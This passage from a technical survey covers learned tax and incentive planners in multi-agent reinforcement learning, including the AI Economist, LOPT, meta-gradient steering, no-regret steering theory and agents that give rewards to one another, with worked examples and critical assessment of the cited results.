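Both of these elasticities come from the four-agent economy. To get the first, Zheng and colleagues trained agents under a range of flat taxes and fitted a line to the results:

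$$\log Z=e\,\log(1-\tau)+\text{constant},$$

where Z is the agents' total income. The slope was about 0.87. For the second, they put one elasticity after another into the formula, trained agents under each resulting tax, and looked for the highest welfare. The best value was around 3 for both objectives. The difference is large. When a flat tax rises from 20% to 28%, agents keep 10% less of each coin. An elasticity of 0.87 implies that income falls by 9%, and an elasticity of 3 implies 27%.

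Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade. The formula assumes that a tax on one agent's income doesn't affect what the others earn. In Gather-Trade-Build, only the most skilled agent earns enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the rate in that bracket rises, this agent buys less wood and stone, their prices fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less. The formula leaves out this loss, which falls on the agents with the highest welfare weights. A higher elasticity crudely compensates for this omission by lowering all the rates.

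The regression can't measure the whole loss either, because it uses total income. Payments for wood and stone cancel out in that total, since one agent's spending is another's income. If the price of wood falls while the number of houses stays the same, the gatherers earn less but total income doesn't change.

Trade may not be the only cause of the gap. The formula in this form also assumes that each agent decides once how much to work and that an extra coin is worth the same to an agent however many it has, and neither is true in Gather-Trade-Build. Running the economy without trading would show how much of the gap is due to trade.

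### How the learned taxes compare

Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner where the formula should be right. In this simpler economy, 100 agents each choose their hours of work once. An agent with hourly wage ν that works l hours gets its income after tax and rebate minus 0.0005 l^3.5. Ignoring the agent's tiny share of the rebate on its own tax, its best choice is

$$l=\Big(\frac{(1-\tau)\,\nu}{0.00175}\Big)^{0.4},$$

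so the elasticity is exactly 0.4 for everyone. An agent with a wage of 10 works about 32 hours without tax and 24 hours at a rate of 50%. Nobody trades, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's. The learned tax schedule closely matched the Saez schedule, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. The federal schedule did substantially worse, as did having no tax. The planner can evidently find a good answer when one is known, but this economy has none of the features that make Gather-Trade-Build hard.

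In Gather-Trade-Build itself, the planner did better than the Saez tax. The table gives its gains in Open-Quadrant, averaged over ten runs.

| Objective | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Utility weighted by inverse income | over 8% | over 2% |
| Equality times productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

The planner also had the highest average score in four other scenarios. Each has ten agents on a map that water divides into two halves, one with wood and stone and the other with only stone. The scenarios differ in which agents start where. The differences between the planner and the other taxes were all statistically significant, except the difference from the federal schedule on equality times productivity in one scenario.

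Zheng and colleagues gave the Saez tax the best-performing elasticity for each scenario and objective, which made it a stronger baseline than the regression estimate would have. But its inverse-income weights put it at a disadvantage on equality times productivity, because they don't match that objective. A Saez tax with matching weights would have a lower G at the top and would set higher rates there, so part of the 12% may come from this mismatch.

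The 8% is harder to interpret because utility has no natural zero. Adding the same constant to every agent's utility would change the percentage without changing anything in the economy. Equality times productivity is measured in coins, so a gain of 12% has a clearer meaning.

### The schedule the planner learned

In most income tax systems, marginal rates rise with income, but the Saez rates in Gather-Trade-Build fall because the simulated incomes have a thinner upper tail than real ones. For the top bracket, a = m/(m − 510), where m is the average income of the agents in it. If m is 600, then a ≈ 6.7, and with G = 0.4 and e = 3, the top rate would be only 2.9%.

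With four agents in Open-Quadrant, the learned tax schedule has its highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on incomes from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510.

One advantage of this shape is that the planner can collect a lot from high earners without discouraging them much from earning more. Suppose the rate is 60% between 39 and 160 coins and 10% from there to 510. An agent that earns 300 coins pays 72.6 on the middle part of its income whether or not it builds another house, and it gives up only 10% of what the next house earns. The drawback is that an agent that earns 100 coins has less reason to earn more, because it loses 60% of any further income up to 160 coins.

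The simulation results fit this account. Compared with the other taxes, at least 64% more yearly incomes fell between 204 and 510 coins. The least skilled agents earned 9% more from trading, as expected if the builder kept buying materials. The most skilled agent transferred 46% more to the others through taxes and rebates, and equality was at least 9% higher. But 92% fewer incomes reached the top bracket, and productivity was highest with no tax, as it was in every scenario. The uneven rates also allow tax gaming, in which agents move income between years to pay less.

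This explanation doesn't apply to every scenario. With ten agents, the schedule depends on the planner's objective, and rates are lower overall when the objective is equality times productivity. On the divided map, with the same objective, the rate between 204 and 510 coins is lower than the rates below 84 coins if the two most skilled agents start in the half with both materials, and higher if they don't. Zheng and colleagues say they can't give an intuitive explanation of these differences. They see the differences as a sign that the planner adapts to its circumstances, but a government would find such a tax hard to justify to taxpayers.

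Later work uses larger populations. Rawat describes TaxAI (Mi and colleagues, 2024), a model that draws on US data and can simulate up to 10,000 households, although its multi-agent benchmark ran with 100. In 2025, Mi and colleagues reached 1,000 households by having each one respond to the distribution of the others' actions instead of to every other household separately, so the number of interactions grows in proportion to the population rather than to its square.

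Output per person under the learned policy was four times that under the Saez tax and nineteen times that under the 2022 federal schedule. Effects this large probably reflect the model economy more than the taxes, since no plausible income tax reform would multiply a country's output by nineteen.

### Learning a Pigouvian tax

Hua and colleagues apply the same two-level idea to social dilemmas. Their method, Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax (LOPT), trains the planner with the personalized tax and allowance rates described in the previous section.

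Calculating an agent's externality directly requires knowing the best joint action, which nobody knows in Cleanup. LOPT instead trains the planner by policy gradient to maximize the sum of the agents' rewards, while the agents learn from their rewards after taxes and allowances. Hua and colleagues then treat each agent's resulting tax or allowance as an estimate of its externality.

They support this with two theorems, neither of which accounts for how the agents influence one another. According to the first, suitable rates always exist. The tax rate for a harmful action is the externality divided by the agent's own reward, which can exceed 100%. For example, when both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 1 and does harm of 3, so the rate would need to be 300%. The network that sets the rates can only output values between 0 and 100%, so the rest of the incentive has to come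 from paying agents that cooperate.

The second and more important theorem is that a planner that maximizes total reward produces a tax "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal Pigouvian tax. The proof is by contradiction: if some agent still preferred a harmful action under the learned tax, a better tax would exist, so the planner couldn't have found the maximum. But this only shows that the learned tax is large enough to deter the action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma any charge above 1 does that, and total reward is the same whether the charge is 1.5 or 3. The learned tax can therefore show which agents do harm and which do good, but not how much.

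In practice the planner also has a bank, where it saves tax revenue to pay out later. Cleanup needs something like this because clearing waste may not produce apples right away. If the bank starts empty, the planner can't reward the first cleaners in an episode until others have harvested apples and paid tax on them.

Hua and colleagues tested LOPT in Escape Room with two and three agents, and in Cleanup with two and five. They compared it with several kinds of learner:

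- ordinary reinforcement learners that receive no incentives;
- learners with extra actions for giving reward to others;
- LIO, the method of Yang and colleagues (2020) in which agents learn whom to reward;
- learners with a built-in dislike of inequality;
- learners that model one another's behavior (MOA), or that get additional reward for curiosity and influence (SCM).

| Test | LOPT | Other methods |
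|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, 2 and 3 agents | Reaches the best totals, 9 and 8 | Ordinary learners fail; LIO comes close but fluctuates |
| Cleanup, 2 agents, 7 × 7 map | Close to the best total | Most also come close; LIO does not |
| Cleanup, 2 agents, 10 × 10 map | Close to the best total | Inequality-averse and some reward-giving learners do much worse than ordinary ones |
| Cleanup, 5 agents, 18 × 25 map | Highest total | PPO, MOA and SCM do worse |

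The paper prints the two Escape Room totals in the opposite order, which doesn't fit the rules of the game. LOPT's agents also finish Escape Room in a single step, the fastest possible. The paper shows the Cleanup totals only as learning curves.

The five-agent game is the most demanding, with episodes of 1,000 steps instead of 50 and apples that grow back much more slowly. In an example episode, one agent cleaned full-time, two only harvested, and two did both. As one would expect from a Pigouvian tax, the full-time cleaner received large allowances, the full-time harvesters paid heavy taxes, and the other two received allowances when they cleaned and paid tax when they harvested.

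The comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. On the smallest Cleanup map, ordinary selfish learners also come close to the best total, so that version is hardly a dilemma. In Escape Room, LOPT used ten times the learning rate of LIO and the ordinary learners, which could account for much of its faster learning. In the five-agent game, only LOPT had a central planner that observes everything and can move reward between agents. Its lead there shows that such a planner helps, but showing that the Pigouvian design is the reason would take a comparison with another kind of central planner.

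It is also unclear how LOPT's planner learns what its taxes do. As Hua and colleagues describe the method, the planner sets its rates after the agents have acted, and the agents don't observe the rates. A tax therefore can't change behavior until the agents update their policies after the episode, and an ordinary policy gradient gives the planner no credit for effects that come after the episode ends. The AI Economist avoids much of this problem by showing its agents the tax rates, while meta-gradient planners deal with it by calculating how a payment will change what the agents learn.

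## Training a planner to anticipate how agents learn

Agents respond to a payment only after they have updated their policies, so a planner trained with ordinary reinforcement learning counts the cost of the payment but misses its benefit. The planner can correct for this by calculating how the payment will change the agents' next update and scoring the behavior that follows. This requires knowing how the agents learn. A separate line of theory assumes only that the agents learn well enough in the long run, by whatever method.

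### Looking through one update

Suppose an agent pulls a lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter. It starts at θ = 0, so p = 0.5. Each pull costs the agent 1 and brings the planner 10, and the planner pays x for it. The agent's expected reward is p(x − 1). The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 takes the agent to

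$$\theta'=\theta+p(1-p)(x-1)=0.25\,(x-1).$$

A planner that treats the agent's behavior p as fixed chooses the payment x to maximize p(10 − x). The gradient with respect to x is −p, which is −0.5 at every x. Raising the payment always lowers the planner's score, so it never starts to pay.

Now let the planner maximize p′(10 − x) instead, where p′ is the probability of a pull after the agent's step. The chain rule gives

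$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[p'(10-x)\big]=p'(1-p')\cdot p(1-p)\cdot(10-x)-p'.$$

The first factor measures how much the new probability changes with θ′, the second measures how much θ′ changes with the payment, and the third is what the planner keeps from a pull. Without a payment (x = 0), the agent's step takes θ′ to −0.25 and p′ to 0.438. The gradient is then 0.246 × 0.25 × 10 − 0.438 = 0.615 − 0.438, or about +0.18, so the planner starts to pay.

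A payment below 1 doesn't make pulling worthwhile, but it already helps here because the agent unlearns the action more slowly.

The general formula has the same two parts. Let F be the planner's objective after payments, η the parameters of its incentive scheme, J^i the expected return of agent i, and α the agents' learning rate. Each agent moves from θ^i to θ̂^i = θ^i + α∇J^i, and

$$\nabla_\eta F\big(\eta,\hat\theta(\eta)\big)=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\eta}+\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial\hat\theta^{i}}{\partial\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\hat\theta^{i}},\qquad \frac{\partial\hat\theta^{i}}{\partial\eta}=\alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\eta}\nabla_{\theta^{i}}J^{i}(\theta;\eta).$$

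The meta-gradient consists of the first term, which is the direct cost (−0.438 in the example), and the summation, which is the effect that passes through the agents' learning (0.615).

Looking one update ahead can still leave the planner earning much less than it could, though. Suppose the planner and the agent keep taking turns, both with a learning rate of 1. The payment passes 1 after seven updates, by which time the agent pulls the lever only 30% of the time. The agent then starts pulling more often, which makes each increase in the payment more expensive and reduces how much a single further update can add. The planner cuts the payment again, and after some swings the payment settles at 1 and the pull rate at about 55%. The planner then earns about 5 per round, but it could earn almost 9 by paying slightly more than 1 and waiting for the agent to finish learning.

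The planner does even worse when the agent rarely pulls to begin with. At p = 0.1 and x = 0 the gradient is about −0.02, so even the planner that looks ahead never starts to pay. Looking further ahead would help in both cases, as would giving the payments less weight in the planner's objective.

### Steering two players in three games

Baumann and colleagues used one-step foresight in 2018 to train a planner that rewards and punishes two players. They adapted it from LOLA, a method in which a player shapes its opponent's learning to its own advantage. Their planner maximizes V, the sum of the players' own rewards, at the parameters that the players will have after their next update Δθ. For small updates,

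$$V(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx V(\theta)+\sum_i(\Delta\theta_i)^{\top}\nabla_i V(\theta).$$

Only Δθ depends on the planner's choices, so the planner needs the derivative of each player's update and the direction in which that player's parameters raise total reward. The approximation computes this direction from the old policies. In the lever example, it would give 0.625 instead of 0.615 for the benefit of a payment.

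Each player in the experiments has a single parameter, like the lever agent, and the planner's penalty for intervening has a weight of only 0.0002. The planner got both players to cooperate in about 99% of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues then switched it off and let the players learn for another 4,000 episodes. The highest possible total reward in each game is 6.

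| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward, never a planner | 2.02 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| Total reward with the planner | 5.98 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
| Total reward after switching it off | 2.60 | 5.73 | 5.99 |
| Mutual cooperation after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasts in Stag Hunt because two players who both cooperate have no reason to change. The planner can stop intervening once both cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, so defection returns. It had not returned completely after 4,000 episodes, since a total of 2.60 means that the two players' probabilities of cooperating still added up to 30% on average.

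In Chicken, one or both players drift back to defecting, and results vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Cooperation matters less in this game, however, because the players already earn a total reward of 5.5 when one defects and the other gives way. Near-perfect cooperation raises that total by only about a tenth.

A planner that stays on in the Prisoner's Dilemma intervenes less and less per round, because it seldom has to impose its fines. Requiring it to balance its budget made cooperation less reliable in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. It also reduced the average intervention per round from 0.77 to 0.61 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 0.41 to 0.31 in Chicken, and from 0.45 to 0.19 in Stag Hunt. The drop is largest in Stag Hunt, probably because a planner that can only redistribute has little to do in runs stuck in mutual defection.

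The method also brought ten players to a high rate of cooperation in a larger version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. All of these games last one round and have no states. In the best-performing setup, the planner has access to every player's parameter and the exact payoff gradients. Baumann and colleagues suggest that a planner without this access could fit a model of each player to its observed actions, but they leave testing this to future work.

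### MetaGrad

Yang and colleagues brought the approach to games with states and neural-network agents in 2022, in a method they call MetaGrad. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The agents have a recorded episode, played under the current incentives.
2. Each agent updates its policy on that episode.
3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies. This is the validation trajectory.
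4. The planner measures welfare on the new episode and follows the gradient back through a copy of the agents' update to the parameters of the incentive scheme.
5. The new episode becomes the recorded episode of the next iteration, so validation costs no extra simulation.

The validation trajectory serves the same purpose as the test set in ordinary machine learning. If the planner used the first episode instead, it would be scoring behavior that that episode's incentives had not yet influenced. The planner could in principle wait for several agent updates before measuring, but all the experiments use one.

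Baumann's planner predicts the effect of an update without observing it. Yang and colleagues tested this method in the two-player Escape Room. It learned more slowly than MetaGrad and became numerically unstable, so they stopped its runs after 6,000 episodes.

In Escape Room, the planner could add between 0 and 2 to an agent's reward for each type of action. With five players, two of whom must pull the lever, MetaGrad reached the best possible score of about 26 after payments. With ten players, five of whom must pull, it reached the best score of about 40. In the two-player game, the agent at the lever received slightly more than 1 through most of training, while the payments to the agent at the door fell to zero.

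The comparison method was a planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning at the same pace as the agents. Yang and colleagues call it dual-RL and regard it as formally equivalent to the AI Economist. It failed in Escape Room, whether it chose from a few fixed payments or from a continuous range. Such a planner can learn only by coincidence, because it gets credit for a payment's effect only if the payment improves behavior in a later episode and the planner happens to make the same payment again in that episode. One of eight runs did succeed, and it had the same random seed as the search that chose the training settings.

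MetaGrad still looks only one update ahead, so the lever example suggests it could have stopped at a half-trained agent. The way it handles cost may be part of the reason it didn't. In Escape Room, it optimizes the cost of payments separately, with a learning rate about 13 times lower than the one for welfare. The planner therefore first learns what changes behavior, and later learns to spend less.

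In Cleanup, on a 7 × 7 map with two agents, MetaGrad rewarded one agent for cleaning while the other harvested apples, and total reward was high. Under the dual-RL planner, the agents cleaned only occasionally, competed for the same apples and received little reward. Yang and colleagues show these totals only as learning curves. Hua and colleagues later found that ordinary learners come close to the best total on a 7 × 7 map without any incentives, so the failure of dual-RL may be partly due to how Yang and colleagues trained their agents.

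The tax experiments in Gather-Trade-Build used a smaller map of 15 by 15 cells and episodes of 100 steps. Yang and colleagues first trained everything from scratch, without the staged introduction of taxes that the AI Economist needed. MetaGrad ended with higher welfare, measured as equality times productivity, than both dual-RL and the federal schedule.

The gain came from productivity, since equality was lower than under the federal schedule. But the less skilled agents had higher incomes after redistribution, because they sold more materials to the builders. The planner set a high rate on the lowest bracket and a lower one on the next. As in the earlier worked example, a tax on the lowest bracket hardly affects agents when they all earn more than the bracket covers.

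When every method used staged training, MetaGrad again beat dual-RL. It also beat the federal schedule in three of four runs, but in the fourth, welfare dropped abruptly after about 150,000 episodes. Dual-RL never overtook the federal schedule, which contradicts what Zheng and colleagues found with their own planner.

Several differences could explain the contradiction. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the AI Economist's method from the published description. They trained for 200,000 episodes of 100 steps, or 20 million steps, while Zheng and colleagues used 1 billion in the taxed phase alone. Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by starting with 128 combinations and discarding the worse half every 500 episodes, until one remained after 3,500. This favors settings that do well early, even though a tax planner that looks good early may be setting the wrong taxes.

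MetaGrad itself went through such a phase. In one staged run, welfare peaked after 1,300 episodes, when the planner taxed the skilled agents so heavily that everyone had nearly the same income. Equality rose at once, but production fell only as the agents learned that building no longer paid, reaching its lowest point near episode 8,900. The planner then lowered its rates and production recovered. As in the lever example, the planner was short-sighted because it looked only one update ahead, when the agents had barely begun to respond.

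Yang and colleagues also explain why dual-RL fails less badly in Gather-Trade-Build than in Escape Room. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build can earn something at almost any tax rate, so the planner always gets a signal to learn from. In Escape Room and Cleanup, a payment below the threshold eventually leaves the agents earning nothing, which gives an ordinary planner nothing to learn from.

MetaGrad requires each agent's reward to be a differentiable function of the incentive, so that the planner can calculate how a slightly higher payment or tax changes that reward. Additive payments and bracketed taxes qualify, but a rule that bans an action doesn't. The planner also needs the agents' policy parameters, their gradients and the rule that updates the parameters.

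Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the parameters with a model fitted to each agent's behavior, as earlier methods have done, but they don't test this with MetaGrad. Even a perfect copy of an agent's current policy wouldn't reveal its learning rule. Companies that run competing agents would have good reason to withhold this information, since a planner that can predict how those agents learn can also profit from it.

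### Steering without knowing the learning rule

The theoretical work assumes a guarantee about the agents' results instead of modeling their updates. An agent's regret over T rounds is what its best fixed choice would have earned minus what the agent actually earned, counting payments in both. An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round goes to zero, whatever the other players do. The total regret of many standard algorithms grows like √T.

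In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) ask when a planner can lead no-regret learners to a chosen outcome while its average payment shrinks to zero. Their planner knows the game and an upper limit R(T) on each player's regret. It can pay players but not fine them. In the basic version, the target must be a pure Nash equilibrium, a fixed action for each player such that nobody gains by being the only one to switch.

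Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A player that follows the target receives a small bonus α if everyone else follows it too, and 1 + α if anyone doesn't. Take the Stag Hunt of the earlier experiments, with its rewards divided by 3 so that they fit this range:

| Other player's move | Cooperate, without payment | Cooperate, with payment | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 1 | 1 + α | 2/3 |
| Defects | 0 | 1 + α | 1/3 |

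The payments make cooperating the better choice in both rows. The planner makes the large payment only in rounds where exactly one player cooperates, and these rounds become rare as the players learn.

In the proof, the bonus makes following the target always better by at least α, so a player whose total regret is at most R(T) can depart from the target in at most R(T)/α rounds. A larger bonus reduces departures but increases spending in every round. If R(T) = √T, the α that best balances the two shrinks like T^(−1/4), as do the average payment and the distance from the target.

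With two players, the theorem's upper bound on the average payment falls slowly, to about 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.06 after a hundred million. The bound describes the worst case, and actual learners may do much better.

A fixed total budget B isn't enough, however large it is. In a game with a good and a bad equilibrium, the players could stay at the bad one, leave it only when the payments make that worthwhile, and still satisfy the no-regret condition. The planner must spend at least half a unit in each round that it draws them away, so it can do this in at most 2B rounds.

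In games with several moves, the result depends on what the planner observes. A planner that sees only actual play can't check a player's full strategy, which includes what the player would have done in situations that never came up.

| Setting | Limit on a single payment | Average payment and distance from target | Rounds needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous move | Constant | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
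| Several moves, full strategies visible | Constant | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Several moves, only actual play visible | Grows like T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |
| Full strategies visible, planner finds the target while steering | Constant | T^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |

When the planner sees only the actions players actually take, no constant limit on payments works for every game. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a version of Stag Hunt in which a player's choice to cooperate is sometimes revealed only at a point the game rarely reaches. A reward at that point has to be large because it is rarely paid, and a reward anywhere else would also go to players who are already at the target. To steer players to an equilibrium in which they randomize, the planner may have to recommend actions as well as pay for them.

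The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet the equilibrium condition, because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium there. A planner restricted to rewards would have to keep paying both cooperators in every round. Baumann's planner could let its spending fall toward zero only because it could also fine defectors. The guarantee is therefore weakest in games where agents gain by exploiting one another, which is where incentives matter most.

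*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops both the equilibrium condition and the assumption that the planner knows the agents' preferences. The planner knows only each agent's available actions and fixed bounds on its utilities. It aims for the best outcome after subtracting payments, which may continue indefinitely if they are worth making. Over T rounds, its average result comes within an amount proportional to T^(−1/4) of that outcome, a benchmark that even a planner that knew all the utilities could beat by only about T^(−1/2).

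Searching for the payment at which an agent switches actions fails to reveal a no-regret learner's preferences, because old payments continue to affect its choices. Such a search might offer 0.5 for pulling a lever, then 0.75 if the agent refuses, and keep halving the interval. But if the agent has already earned K more in total than any fixed action would have earned, its no-regret guarantee does not restrict what it does for about the next K rounds, so a refusal during those rounds gives no information about the current offer.

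In the 2025 algorithm, the planner instead plays against the agent, repeatedly adjusting payments to minimize the agent's total reward while the agent tries to maximize it. They reach equilibrium only when the payments cancel the agent's preferences, so that all its actions are worth the same. For the lever agent, the average payment ends up 1 higher for pulling than for staying put, which reveals the cost of 1. With several agents, the planner sends each one signals that allow the planner to study them separately. The number of rounds grows as a power of the number of joint actions, which multiplies with each added agent. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions.

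For very large populations, Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, use mean-field games, in which each agent responds to the distribution of everyone's behavior. They require the agents to have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole run. If that regret grows like √T and the agents have no rewards of their own, the average payment again shrinks like T^(−1/4). Not knowing how the environment works adds only logarithmic factors in T, along with factors for the number of states and actions. If the agents have unknown private rewards, the planner also pays to top them up to a common maximum, possibly in every round.

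None of these guarantees covers the neural-network agents in Cleanup or Gather-Trade-Build, for which nobody has proved comparable regret bounds. *No-regret* is also a broad assumption that allows agents to behave almost adversarially as long as their cumulative regret stays small. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) questions whether it suits agents with limited information or a bias toward recent events. The paper assumes instead that an agent's next policy depends only on the current state of play and the payments, as it does for the lever agent. Its planner has a set of candidate learning rules and uses the history of play to decide how to steer the agents. This approach falls between MetaGrad, which needs the exact learning rule, and the no-regret results, which need none.

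### Paying others to stop doing harm

Externalities can also give one player a reason to pay another. Suppose an upstream factory sells each unit for 10, and producing q units costs it q²/2. Every unit causes 4 of damage to a firm downstream. The factory produces 10 units and earns 50, while the downstream firm loses 40. At 6 units, the factory would earn 42 and the damage would be 24. If the downstream firm pays the factory 8 to make up for the lost profit, it avoids 16 of damage, and total welfare rises by 8. More generally, by the Coase theorem, private payments lead to the efficient outcome when property rights are clear and bargaining is costless. The usual version of the theorem assumes that both sides know the price, costs and damage.

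In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024), both players learn by trial and error. The upstream player's action affects the downstream player's reward, but not the other way round. Without payments, an upstream player that learns well settles on the action that is best for itself. If that action is bad for the group, the total welfare loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though each player's average regret goes to zero. When the downstream player can offer a payment for a particular action, a suitable strategy makes the average welfare loss go to zero.

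The result depends on how Scheid and colleagues measure the upstream player's regret. They compare its reward in each round with what the best response to that round's offer would have earned. A good round therefore can't offset a bad one, and the player can't build up a surplus from earlier payments, so searching for the right payment works. This standard, which ordinary no-regret learners don't have to meet, requires the upstream player to see each offer before acting and learn to respond as the offer changes.

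Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, extends the result to an environment with states, such as accumulated pollution, that the agent's actions change over time. There is one paying player, the principal, and one agent. In the first phase, the principal estimates the smallest payment that would make the agent take action a in state s:

$$\tau^{*}_{s}(a)=\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a).$$

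Here Q(s, a) is the most the agent can still earn after taking action a in state s. In the second phase, the principal makes these payments and learns which actions to pay for. Each payment equals what the agent gives up, so the principal's net reward over an episode is the total welfare minus what the agent could have earned by itself, which is constant. The principal therefore maximizes welfare when it maximizes its own net reward.

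The theorem guarantees that average welfare over T episodes approaches the optimum as T grows. It assumes that the agent's total regret is at most proportional to T^κ for some κ below 1, and that every state comes up often in each batch of about T^α episodes. The second assumption is realistic for a small table of states but not for Cleanup, where the state is an image.

As printed, the first assumption doesn't support the theorem. It measures the agent's regret against the policy that would be best without any payments. An agent that always follows this policy has zero regret by that definition, even though no payment would change its behavior. The proof needs the regret measure that Scheid and colleagues use.

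It also needs regret to stay small within each batch. The search finds a payment to a precision of T^(−β), so a wrong response may cost the agent as little as T^(−β). If regret within a batch is at most T^(ακ), the batch contains at most about T^(ακ+β) wrong responses. That is a vanishing share of the batch when β/α < 1 − κ, which is the condition in the theorem. Limiting regret only over the whole run isn't enough. With κ = 0.5, α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the condition holds, yet the agent could respond wrongly throughout a batch and stay within the whole-run limit.

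The paper's simulation is much simpler than the mechanism. An agent travels along a line and can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a costly detour that reduces pollution. Without payments, the agent mostly chose the fast option. A fixed subsidy for the detour, the same in every state, lowered pollution and raised total welfare. Helou set the subsidy in advance to offset the agent's cost, so the experiment shows that a well-chosen payment works but doesn't test whether the two-phase method can find one.

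## Letting agents reward and penalize each other

Competing owners of agents may refuse to give a central planner the information and authority it needs. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster et al., 2021) gives the example of cars from rival companies that share the road with human drivers. The companies may be unwilling or legally unable to reveal what their cars optimize, and people can't publish their rewards, but the cars and human drivers can all penalize each other by honking. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) adds the example of peer-to-peer networks, whose members may not agree on whom to trust with punishment.

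Without a planner, though, no learner is trained to maximize the group's welfare. Suppose an action gains one agent 5 units of reward but loses each of ten others 1. Together, the ten would be better off giving the agent 6 to stop, but none of them would give more than 1 alone, and each would prefer that the others give it.

### A "give reward" action

The simplest scheme gives each agent an extra action that sends reward to another agent. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with ten agents in Harvest, a grid world where apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and never in a patch that the agents have stripped bare. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. The gifting action fires a second beam, which splits a reward of 1 equally among the agents it reaches.

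Lupu and Precup compared three ways of supplying the gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses what it gives. Under the other two rules, it loses nothing and gives from a budget that it can't use for itself. That budget is either 40 per episode or 1 for every two apples the giver collects.

Agents without gifts learned to gather so greedily that they destroyed the apples, and their returns collapsed from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500. Both budget rules led to the same collapse. Under the zero-sum rule, returns barely dipped, and the agents reached their final performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. But all four groups ended up with about the same returns, and by then the agents had almost stopped giving gifts.

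Generosity explains only part of this. In Harvest, agents preserve the apples largely by removing one another from the game, so that fewer of them gather at once. Training also forces agents to try random actions, and a random gift lowers a zero-sum agent's reward by 1 if anyone is in range. Lupu and Precup think these agents learned to remove whoever stood in front of them partly to avoid that penalty. As a result, they already aimed well when the apples began to run out. For most of the time that the other groups were collapsing, the zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, yet kept more of their rivals out of the game.

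There is also some evidence that the agents learned restraint. When Lupu and Precup switched off both beams in trained agents, those from the zero-sum group still gathered more sustainably than the others between episodes 1,500 and 3,000. Testing a beam that subtracted 1 from its user's reward without giving anything to another agent would show how much of the benefit came from the gifts.

Gifts die out because an agent does better by keeping its own reward and accepting gifts from others. In a game played once, a gift action can't create a new Nash equilibrium, since giving only makes the giver worse off, but it can influence which existing equilibrium the agents learn. In the Stag Hunt of the earlier sections, cooperating is better only if the other player cooperates more than half the time. If a player who cooperated alone were sure to receive a gift of 1, cooperating would be better whenever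 the other player had any chance of cooperating. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) describes this kind of effect, in which agents give to each other early in training, which lowers the risk of cooperating, and they learn to hunt together. In repeated games, gifts can also create new equilibria, because one agent can make its behavior depend on receiving them.

In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent splits every reward it earns among itself and the others, based on a computed measure of its relationship with each of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, passing on a quarter of every reward is equivalent to a flat 50% tax with an equal rebate, so cooperation becomes the better move once both players pass on more than a quarter. But the formula that sets the shares is built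 into the agents, and a selfish owner would gain by making its own agent give nothing away.

*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) makes giving a separate yes-or-no decision, with its own learned values, alongside the agent's normal action, so a gift doesn't use up a turn as it does in Harvest. The paper keeps the zero-sum rule and the fixed budget as alternatives. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that this literature treats gifts only as numbers added to a reward, and contrasts these with gifts of objects that another agent needs for its task. Handing over an object requires no access to the other agent's reward function, so it is easier to imagine between systems with different owners.

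### Learning to Incentivize Others

A gift action has the same weakness as a planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, because the giver learns from the reward it gives up but not from the delayed benefit. Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a 2020 method by Yang and colleagues, addresses this by giving each agent two separate learners, a policy that chooses its actions and an incentive function that decides how much reward to give the other agents.

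The incentive function is a neural network. It takes in the agent's own observation and the actions of all the others, and it outputs a payment for each of them, from 0 up to a fixed maximum. An agent can't pay itself or fine anyone. Training repeats four steps:

1. All the agents play an episode and pay each other as their incentive functions dictate.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase its total reward, including the payments it received.
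3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent updates its incentive function, using the new episode to judge how well its payments worked.

In the last step, agent i adjusts the parameters η^i of its incentive function to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat r^{\,i}_t\Big]-\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{j\neq i}p^{\,j}_t .$$

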